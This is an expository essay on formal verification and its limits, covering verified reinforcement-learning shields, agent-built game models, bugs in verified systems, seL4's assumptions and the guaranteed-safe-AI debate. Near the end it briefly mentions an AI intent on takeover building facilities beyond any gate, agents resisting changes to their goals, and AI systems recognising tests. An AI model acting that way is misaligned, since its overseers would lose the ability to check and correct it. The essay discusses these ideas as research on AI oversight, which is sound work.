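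Next, they made the model wrong by adding a disturbance it did not include. At each step, the gap between the cars had a 5% chance of shrinking by an extra 2 units. The monitored policies now crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, compared with roughly 10,500 to 11,000 without monitors. No theorem covers this case. After a move that does not fit the model, the method allows the agent any action, on the grounds that the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer one over another. In a variant, the agent gets a reward for returning to situations that the model describes. With the largest disturbances they tried, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

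### Several candidate models

The train overran because its controller relied on a single, optimistic model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) proposes starting with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every candidate, and it discards any candidate that contradicts an observed move of the environment.

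For the train, the candidates might be braking at 1 m/s² and at 0.8 m/s². At first, when the train is moving at 20 m/s, the controller needs at least 282.9 m of room before it can accelerate. If one second of braking slows the train from 20 to 19 m/s, this rules out the weaker brakes, and the required distance falls to 230.4 m. If the train slows only to 19.2 m/s, this rules out the stronger brakes, but the required distance stays the same because the controller already allowed for the weaker ones. With this method, the controller starts out cautious, and its observations can only relax its restrictions.

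The guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is accurate. If the true braking is 0.6 m/s², the first second of braking contradicts both candidates and no proof remains. Adding candidates makes this less likely, but the agent also needs at least one action that is safe under all of them, which gets harder to find as the list grows. Engineers can produce candidates by applying standard changes to a model and its proof together, such as adding noise or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

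The agent can also experiment by preferring safe actions whose results will distinguish the candidates. Fulton and Platzer prove that if such an action is available in every state for every wrong candidate, the agent eventually discards all the wrong ones with probability 1.

They tested the method on cruise control with an unknown factor that made the car's acceleration stronger or weaker than commanded. The factor could change between episodes but not within one. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no safety violations, 204 fewer crashes than their 2018 method, and a higher reward.

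### Bounds that tighten during operation

A list of candidates is impractical if the unknown is a number that could take any value or that varies from place to place. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (February 2025) uses bounds instead. One of its shields protects a train on a track with unknown slopes. The shield starts with a limit on how strongly any slope can pull the train forward and a limit on how quickly this pull can change along the track. It then uses noisy measurements to tighten its bounds on the pull.

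If the train measured a pull of w at some earlier point, the pull at its current position is at most

w + k × (distance from that point) + (measurement error).

The error is unknown, so the shield adds a margin large enough to cover it with high probability. Averaging n independent measurements shrinks this margin by a factor of √n, but it also includes measurements from farther away, which increases the distance term.

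Suppose the train brakes at 1 m/s² on level track, and no slope pulls it forward by more than 0.2 m/s². The train then brakes at 0.8 m/s² or more, so it can stop from 20 m/s within 250 m. Suppose also that measurements of the pull have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the shield is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong bound. A single measurement then needs a margin of 0.475 m/s². If the measured pull is zero, the resulting bound is looser than the known limit of 0.2 m/s², so the shield uses the known limit. If the slope is constant, the average of 25 measurements needs a margin of only 0.095 m/s². If that average is zero, the shield can use a braking rate of 0.905 m/s², which reduces the stopping distance to 221 m.

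Each time the shield tightens a bound using noisy measurements, it uses up part of a safety budget, the total acceptable probability of failure. Once the budget is gone, the shield stops making these updates but keeps the bounds it already has. The whole run is therefore safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget, however long it lasts.

The agent may decide how much budget to spend and which measurements to average, but it must do so without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep only the measurements that happen to suggest a gentle slope. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later step, because earlier measurements may have influenced where the agent went next.

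This guarantee applies only in compatible environments. Besides the condition on transitions described earlier, the full definition requires:

- a function that assigns a model state to each real state, and another that assigns a model action to each real action,
- true values for the unknown quantities, such as the slope at each point of the track, that satisfy the shield's assumptions, and
- measurements whose errors follow the stated probability distribution.

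The shield works out which model in a family fits best, assuming that one of them is right, but it does not test whether its environment is compatible. A sensor that always reads too low would violate this assumption, and wet leaves on the rails might too. One could add a model monitor to detect such cases, but the fallback would again need enough room.

The researchers tested adaptive shields in four simulated case studies, comparing agents with no shield, with a shield that kept its initial bounds, and with an adaptive shield. The return is the total reward per episode after training.

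| Task | What the shield has to find out | Crashes in training without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with fixed bounds | Return with adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A train carries goods back and forth over a hill | The slope of the track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| A train runs on many different tracks | The slope of each new track | 103 and 94 | 10.0 and 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
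| A robot with a lamp crosses a river at night | The position of the bridge | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| An aircraft avoids another aircraft | Whether the other aircraft follows the avoidance rules | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

The two values for the second task come from two versions of it, one with irregular tracks and accurate sensors, and one with smoother tracks and noisier sensors. The agents learned to average small batches of measurements in the first version and larger batches in the second.

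Agents with either kind of shield never crashed, during or after training. The theorem predicts this for compatible environments, so the result is little evidence that a real railway would be compatible. Fixed bounds greatly reduced the agents' returns, and adaptive bounds recovered at least half of the loss in every task. The robot never learned to cross the river with fixed bounds, but with adaptive bounds it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

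### Learning the model itself

In the methods so far, engineers supply the models. Pan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, instead have an AI agent develop a model of an unfamiliar game while playing it. They use ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that don't reveal their rules or goals. The agent writes its guesses about the rules as short programs. After each batch of moves, the system tests every rule on all the moves recorded so far, and the agent can't continue playing until it has corrected or withdrawn the rules that fail. It then simplifies the rules, translates them into Lean and proves claims about them.

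Some of these are claims that a plan, meaning a sequence of actions, wins the level. Lean confirmed a winning plan for each of the 183 levels in the 25 public games. Such a claim is easy to check in reality by carrying out the plan, and the agent had done so for each of these levels.

Other claims are that no sequence of actions can win within a given budget. Such a claim has the logical form of a safety property, with winning as the bad outcome. If the model lacks a move that the real game allows, the claim can be true in the model but false in the game.

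Pan and colleagues tested this with two modified levels of one game. The levels had budgets of 18 and 35, but winning required at least 19 and 36, so neither could be won. The system played each level in three separate runs, and in all six it produced a valid Lean proof that its model contained no win within the budget. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had coding tools but not this method, produced no such proof in twelve runs.

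In two of the six runs, however, the model lacked moves that were possible in the real environment, so the minimum cost the system proved was too high. In one run, the agent had not discovered that its block collects fuel by growing onto it. Its proof gave a minimum cost of 20 instead of 19, so with a budget of 19 it would have declared a winnable level impossible. In the other run, the agent attributed a failed shot to limited range, when terrain had blocked it. The proved minimum was 47, where 37 was correct by that run's way of counting. In both runs, the rules had passed the test on recorded moves and the proofs contained no logical errors. When the researchers revealed only that a lower-cost win existed, the agent found both mistakes and proved the correct minimum costs.

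A proof can also show where to look for such mistakes. The researchers planted one wrong rule in a correct model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move on which the model and the game disagreed. It succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts. It succeeded in 29 when given a list of the rules the proof relied on, and in 30 when told which rule was wrong.

Pan and colleagues also show that an impossibility proof can transfer even if the model is not a full over-approximation. If a level is winnable, at least one winning sequence is optimal, so the model only needs to reproduce every optimal winning sequence and may omit other moves. This is hard to check without already knowing whether the level is winnable. The researchers had the game's own program and could search every relevant move, which let them extend five of the six proofs to the game itself. Most environments outside games have no such program.

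### What recorded moves show about unseen ones

A single move that contradicts the model proves it wrong, but agreement shows only that the model is right about the recorded moves. Whether it is right about other moves depends on whether its rules describe the environment's actual mechanism, and we may not be able to tell that from the record.

In one of the games that Pan and colleagues studied, the agent's first rules fitted the recorded moves but rejected 30 to 33% of valid moves on new screens. The agent had recorded energy loss from bumping into a wall on only two levels, and its rules deducted energy for bumps only on those levels. After simplification, a single rule deducted energy for bumps on every level, and the rules accepted more than 99% of valid moves on new screens. Both sets of rules fitted the recorded moves, so testing against those moves alone could not show which set was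 better.

Rare events are a further problem. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studies game models that language models write and that developers test on randomly played games. If a rule comes into play in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N.

In one board game, a tiebreak rule decided only 2.5% of random games, but it decides about half of all games between competent players. Ten random games have a 78% chance of missing the rule, and a hundred have an 8% chance. A model without this rule passed the test with a perfect score and was right about at least 98% of the states that came up in planning. Yet a program that planned with it won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a program that planned with the correct model. In these experiments, the language models did not find the missing rule when given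 more examples.

By the same reasoning, if a model agrees with N random games, then with confidence 1 − δ, the chance that another random game would reveal an error is at most ln(1/δ)/N. For 2,000 games and 99% confidence, this bound is 0.23%. The calculation assumes that the model was final before the test. If someone revises a model until it fits the recorded games, its agreement with them is no longer independent evidence.

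The bound also applies only to games played in the same way as the recorded ones. Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon, in which good play leads to a situation that random play almost never reaches. A model that was wrong about this situation passed all 8,156 checks from random games, but a program that planned with it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player exposed the error.

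A new agent may encounter situations that earlier agents did not. A run-time monitor still checks the environment's moves in these situations, but only after they happen. Suppose a railway has records of 10,000 stops, all on dry rails and all with braking of 1 m/s². These records are good evidence about the next stop on dry rails. But on the first wet day, the monitor won't detect the weaker braking until the train has begun to brake, so the controller must have left extra stopping distance beforehand.

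## Failures of verified systems and the step from model to world

A verified system can fail even when its proof is correct, because the proof relies on assumptions about the system's environment. The clearest examples are in software, where anyone can read both the verified code and the code that the proof makes assumptions about.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several servers that exchange messages and have to stay consistent even if some crash. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar stores data so that no client should see an effect without its cause. IronFleet's proof uses refinement.

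The researchers read the code and documentation, listed functions that might be missing or wrong, and tested their guesses. They also wrote a program that made the network and the disk misbehave in ways that operating systems permit, for example by delivering a message twice. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they did the same with known bugs from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

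| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the first row are good evidence for verification. The researchers searched for more than eight months and specifically included protocol bugs, which are common elsewhere. They counted 12 such bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used unverified systems.

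Most of the bugs were in the connecting code. The verified part of each system relies on an environment model, which describes how this code and the network behave. In Chapar's model, each message arrives exactly once, but the real network can deliver a message twice. Suppose client A writes "NA" to an entry and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" to a second entry. If the network delivers A's first message again, "NA" overwrites "Request", and client C can read the reply without the request that prompted it. This violates the property proved for Chapar. The repeated delivery is a move of the real environment that the model lacks, so the move condition failed.

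Verdi had a similar problem with its disk. Every 1,000 events it saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash in between lost the data. Verdi's proof also did not cover memory use, and it missed a bug in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function used more memory the further a recovering server had fallen behind, and when the gap exceeded 500,000 requests, it crashed the server that was helping the other recover.

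The two specification bugs would have let faulty programs pass. IronFleet's code recognizes repeated requests and carries them out only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They also proved from the specification that a counter could reach any value after a single operation. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the required property differently. In Chapar, a check in a sample client program tested a condition that the program had just established, so it could never fail. The rule about tool calls in Moon and Varshney's second workflow was similarly empty.

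The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool, which runs the verifier on each file and reads its output. The tool stopped reading at the line that gives the number of errors, so it missed a later line showing that the prover had crashed. A crashed prover finds no errors, so the tool treated the crash as a success. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet crashed because of incompatible libraries, and the tool then accepted every program, including ones that asserted an obvious falsehood.

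These cases show which kinds of assumption fail, but not how often verified systems fail. Estimating a failure rate requires a count of systems and their hours of use, whereas this study covers three research prototypes and only the bugs its researchers found. Fonseca and colleagues also decline to compare total bug counts with the unverified systems, which are much larger and have far more users. They did not examine operating systems, hardware or the cores of the verifiers, so the lack of reported bugs there is not evidence that those parts are reliable. An earlier study they cite also provides a bug count but no failure rate. It tested eleven compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in a verified compiler.

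### What the seL4 proof leaves out

seL4 is the kernel of an operating system, the part that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its proof covers the C code and, on some types of processor, the binary code that actually runs. Its developers publish a list of what remains, *What the Proofs Assume*, which includes the following:

- About 340 lines of assembly code are correct (on ARM processors).
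- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, which requires that nobody tampers with it and that it runs within its operating conditions.
- No device that can write directly to memory misbehaves, for example by overwriting the kernel.

A separate proof shows that secrets do not leak from one program to another, but it also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass. The developers know this is false, because the model omits how the state of the processor's caches affects timing. A cache is a small, fast memory that several programs share, so the time a program needs to read data depends on what other programs have read recently. A program that holds a secret can therefore reveal it through what it reads, and another program can learn the secret by timing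 its own reads.

In terms of simulation relations, the perception condition fails here. The program that does the timing is an agent, and it perceives something in the real environment that the model leaves out. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model.

Adding time to the model isn't enough to close the channel. The kernel would also have to clear the shared parts of the processor whenever it switches between programs, and Sison (2026) reports that every processor in an earlier evaluation had many such parts that could not be cleared. Some could not be turned off either, which made certain timing channels impossible to close. Proving the stronger property therefore requires different hardware. Sison's group has been writing down what the hardware must provide and adding these requirements to the kernel's existing proofs.

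Even so, seL4 and other verified components held up under sustained attack by hired testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, according to Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). seL4's developers regard their list of assumptions as an advantage, because anyone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. They also concede that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that no proof helps if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory, though ordinary testing doesn't help with that either.

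### Proofs relate descriptions to each other

Smith argued in 1985 that this limit applies however good the proof is. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and both are formal descriptions that people wrote. He thought computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

The specification itself may be wrong. Smith's example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. The program always returns 1 and the number itself, so given 14 it returns 1 and 14, and it provably meets its specification. Excluding 1 is not enough, because the program could then return −1 and −14.

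The model may also be wrong about the world, as it was about the rising moon at Thule, and Smith considered this the more serious problem. Testing in a simulation does not solve this, because a simulation tests the program against a model without checking whether that model matches the world.

This argument also applies to the transfer theorem, which relates only descriptions. But with the theorem, people no longer have to trust that a three-state model describes a cart well enough. They have to trust instead that "go" never moves the cart more than 40 cm and that the sensor reads "near" at 100 cm or less, and they can check both with a tape measure.

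The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out in the 1990s where such beliefs belong in an argument. They distinguish three kinds of statement. A requirement describes what people want in the world. A specification describes only what the machine does at its boundary with the world, in terms of the signals that pass between them. Assumptions about the world connect the two, and the thing to prove is that

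assumptions about the world + specification ⇒ requirement.

Another of Smith's examples fits this pattern. He once saw a tractor that was only halfway across an intersection when the light for the crossing traffic turned green. The requirement might be that crossing traffic never gets a green light while a vehicle is in the intersection. The specification might be that the controller waits five seconds between one road's green light and the other's. Meeting the specification ensures the requirement only if every vehicle clears the intersection within five seconds, and the tractor did not. The controller still did what its specification says, so a proof that the program meets its specification would have been correct but would not have protected the tractor driver.

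The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted in egdaylight's blog post about Smith and Jackson, attributes "virtually all" accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. This doesn't mean that code needs no proof, since coding errors may cause so few accidents partly because so much effort already goes into finding them.

### Stating, testing and assigning the assumptions

Proofs can still be worth having even if Smith's argument is right, because a proof identifies exactly which claims about the world people need to check. For example, a traffic engineer can write down the five-second assumption, time a few thousand vehicles, install a detector that holds the red light while something is still in the intersection, and name the office that has to change the setting when slower vehicles start using the road. Without the proof, people might not have noticed that the intersection's safety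 depended on the five-second assumption.

The bug study offers some evidence that this works. Fonseca and colleagues used their experience to build automatic tests that check only the specification, the verification tools and the code at the boundary, not the verified code. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This figure overstates the tests' effectiveness, because the researchers designed them after finding the bugs, but it shows that most of these assumptions could be tested with modest effort. When Fonseca and colleagues reported Chapar's bugs, its developers replied that the proved property holds if the stated properties of the network hold. That is logically correct, but someone still had to make sure that the network had those properties, and apparently no one was responsible for doing so.

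Unwritten assumptions are a harder problem. A list of the early-warning system's assumptions would probably not have included "nothing but missiles reflects radar", because anyone who thought to write that would have realized that the moon reflects it too. One partial remedy is to collect failures of similar systems, as Fonseca and colleagues did when they used known bugs from unverified systems as hints. Another is a run-time monitor, which can detect a deviation with an unforeseen cause if the deviation affects something the monitor measures.

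Smith put more trust in experience. People accept most programs because the programs have worked for a long time in the place where they are used, and this experience includes some failures. Such experience isn't available for a system whose first real test might be a nuclear war. For these cases, he suggested that treaties might slow weapons systems down, which would give people time to notice that a model is wrong.

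### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose applying this style of argument to powerful AI systems. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some bound.

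The paper ranks world models by how much confidence they deserve. Black-box simulators learned from data rank near the bottom, and models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics rank near the top. The paper defines a sound abstraction through a simulation relation, so at that level the whole proposal would apply the transfer theorem with physics as the real environment.

The best argument for the proposal is that, like the Airlock, it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system. A correct proof about a plan holds no matter who wrote it or why, even if the AI system can recognize tests.

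Dalrymple argues, against a common doubt, that a program can compute something reliable about a model with infinitely many states. The method divides the states into finitely many regions and gives each move between regions a range of probabilities wide enough to cover every state in them. The computation finishes, and the resulting bound on the risk is sound relative to the detailed model. However, the bound may be too loose to justify using the AI system's plan. In that case, which Dalrymple calls "a flop rather than a foom", the system stays contained.

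This holds for errors that come from dividing up the states. But if the detailed model lacks something that can happen in the world, the computed risk may be too low, and the plan will pass. Dalrymple considers the computation less difficult than finding a framework in which people and AI systems can build large world models from smaller ones.

### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the fullest criticism. It also addresses stronger claims in an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Dickson starts with current engineering practice. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers formally verified the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect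 software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson then asks what a world model would have to contain to determine whether a given DNA sequence could harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. The model would also need data about the body it describes, and Google's map of one millionth of a human brain took years to make and fills 1.4 petabytes. The FAR.AI talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises the same objection about biology and compares what such a proof would need to a thousand years of progress.

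A reader of Dickson's essay called this a straw man, since nobody has to simulate a body to build a DNA synthesizer that provably will not make certain pathogens. The reader is right that this is much easier to prove, because the proof only has to cover comparing sequences and controlling a machine. However, it does not cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list of prohibited ones. The biology is now in the specification instead of the world model, and experts have to judge whether the list is good enough. That may well be the best available arrangement, and biologists already make such judgements, but it is a weaker guarantee than a proof that the machine cannot cause harm.

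Another objection, from the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, concerns software. Suppose a program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet, and these trigger a flaw that nobody knows about. Proving that a program will never do this would require a description of every system it might contact, including their unknown flaws. An over-approximation could cover the flaws by assuming that any request could break any system, but then every request would count as dangerous and the program could do nothing. A gate with a short list of permitted actions avoids this problem only to the extent that someone understands what those actions can cause.

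In the same comments, Omohundro answered the common objection that no general method can verify arbitrary software. He said engineers don't need one, because they can design systems so that proofs are possible. This is a good reply to many impossibility results, because they concern the worst case, which a designer can avoid. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* describes one such result, that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. The reply doesn't help with modelling bodies and societies, because nobody designed those.

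Omohundro also pointed out that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, so a chain of proofs could in principle link engineering models to those laws. His opponents answered that in practice engineers choose different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, fill the gaps with measurements, and build in large margins to suppress whatever they can't model. One participant was confident that an unlimited computer could work out the freezing point of water from the known laws, but probably agreed with the critics about verification. Knowing the laws does not provide the intermediate proofs or reveal the current state of the system.

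Dickson's last point is that even if a DNA synthesizer comes with a flawless proof, the buyer still needs to know that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with no altered chip or backdoor. Someone using a chatbot on a remote server can't inspect the machine at all. Proofs about physical machines would therefore have to come with continuing inspections, which AI companies may refuse. Supporters of verification recognize the problem. Ammann counts it among the open questions of the programme she directs, and hopes to adapt work on supply-chain security and on computing that protects confidential data.

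The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Dickson expects verification to keep improving code and saving lives on the road. Omohundro explained that he aimed to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, and that this means software, cryptography and hardware. They disagree about whether proofs can cover harms that depend on how human bodies and minds respond. Nobody has yet produced such a proof, and the verified systems described so far suggest that even a network cable or a disk is easy to model wrongly.

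Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time, because it would speed up the proofs but not the modelling. AI has since sped up the proofs, and the game experiments of Pan and colleagues, which produced valid proofs about incomplete models, give some support to the doubt about modelling. However, an AI agent had also built those models, and it repaired them once it knew that something was wrong.

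### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme backed by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, was to use advanced AI in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs.

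The plan has since changed considerably. In November 2025, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI because general AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that team went into software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Ammann has taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

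The programme has moved from power grids and supply chains towards software, where exact models are easiest to get. ARIA's stated reasons are not the critics' objections. AI progressed faster than expected, attacks on computer systems became more urgent, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper came to look less likely. Physical systems remain among the programme's long-term aims, and one of its teams has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to help model them. The change is therefore little evidence about whether models of physical systems can be good enough, but evidence on that question will now take longer to arrive.

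Like the critics, Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to understand and check. Part of her plan's budget therefore goes to tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions to human reviewers. Another part funds research on who should decide what counts as an acceptable risk.

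### When the agent is part of its environment

The transfer theorem treats the agent as a rule outside the environment that receives perceptions and returns actions. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant object that real agents are made of the same physical stuff as their surroundings, and that nothing guarantees that all influence between the two passes through a fixed channel.

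The proof of the theorem relies on this border when it assumes that the agent follows the same rule for the whole run and that the environment's next state depends on the agent only through its action. Both assumptions can fail in an ordinary computer, as seL4's list of assumptions shows. If a faulty device overwrites the kernel's memory, the environment has changed the agent's rule. If a program leaks a secret through the cache, it has affected other programs without taking any action in the model.

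The usual repair is to treat the agent's computer as part of the environment, so that a state of the cart consists of its distance from the wall and the contents of its controller's memory. The result is a single system that runs by itself, and simulation relations transfer safety between such systems by the same induction. If a voltage spike can change the controller's program from "stop" to "go", the move condition now requires the model to include that move. The cart can then crash in the model, and the engineer learns that the cart needs a second brake that doesn't depend on the program.

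This repair has drawbacks. The relation now covers one particular agent, so a new agent needs a new relation. The description also has to include a computer, which is far more complicated than a cart. And things outside the larger system might still affect it. Proofs that hold for every agent don't need a new relation for each one, but they assume that the system is isolated from everything outside it. One commenter on Dickson's essay thought that an AI system intent on taking over would build its own facilities out of sight, beyond the reach of any gate.

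The step from model to world can also fail because someone in the environment knows the agent's rule. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a hazard, and the model gives each door a probability of 1/2. The agent's risk in the model is 50% whichever door it picks. If an enemy uses a copy of the agent to predict its choice and puts the hazard behind that door, the real risk is 100%. Exact safety proofs avoid this problem because their models allow the hazard behind either door without giving probabilities, so the proof has to cover every placement. Probabilistic guarantees need the further assumption that the probabilities do not depend on which agent is running.

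Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a safety layer to agents that can reason about changes to themselves. The layer is meant to keep such an agent from resisting when authorized people change its goals. Holtman proves that it works in a large class of mathematical universes, which he calls non-hostile. In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer. Anyone who builds such an agent therefore has to argue that its real surroundings are non-hostile, and that the machine, including its chips, cables and staff, behaves like the agent in the proof. Security experts will have to assess the first claim and hardware engineers the second, mostly through tests and inspections.
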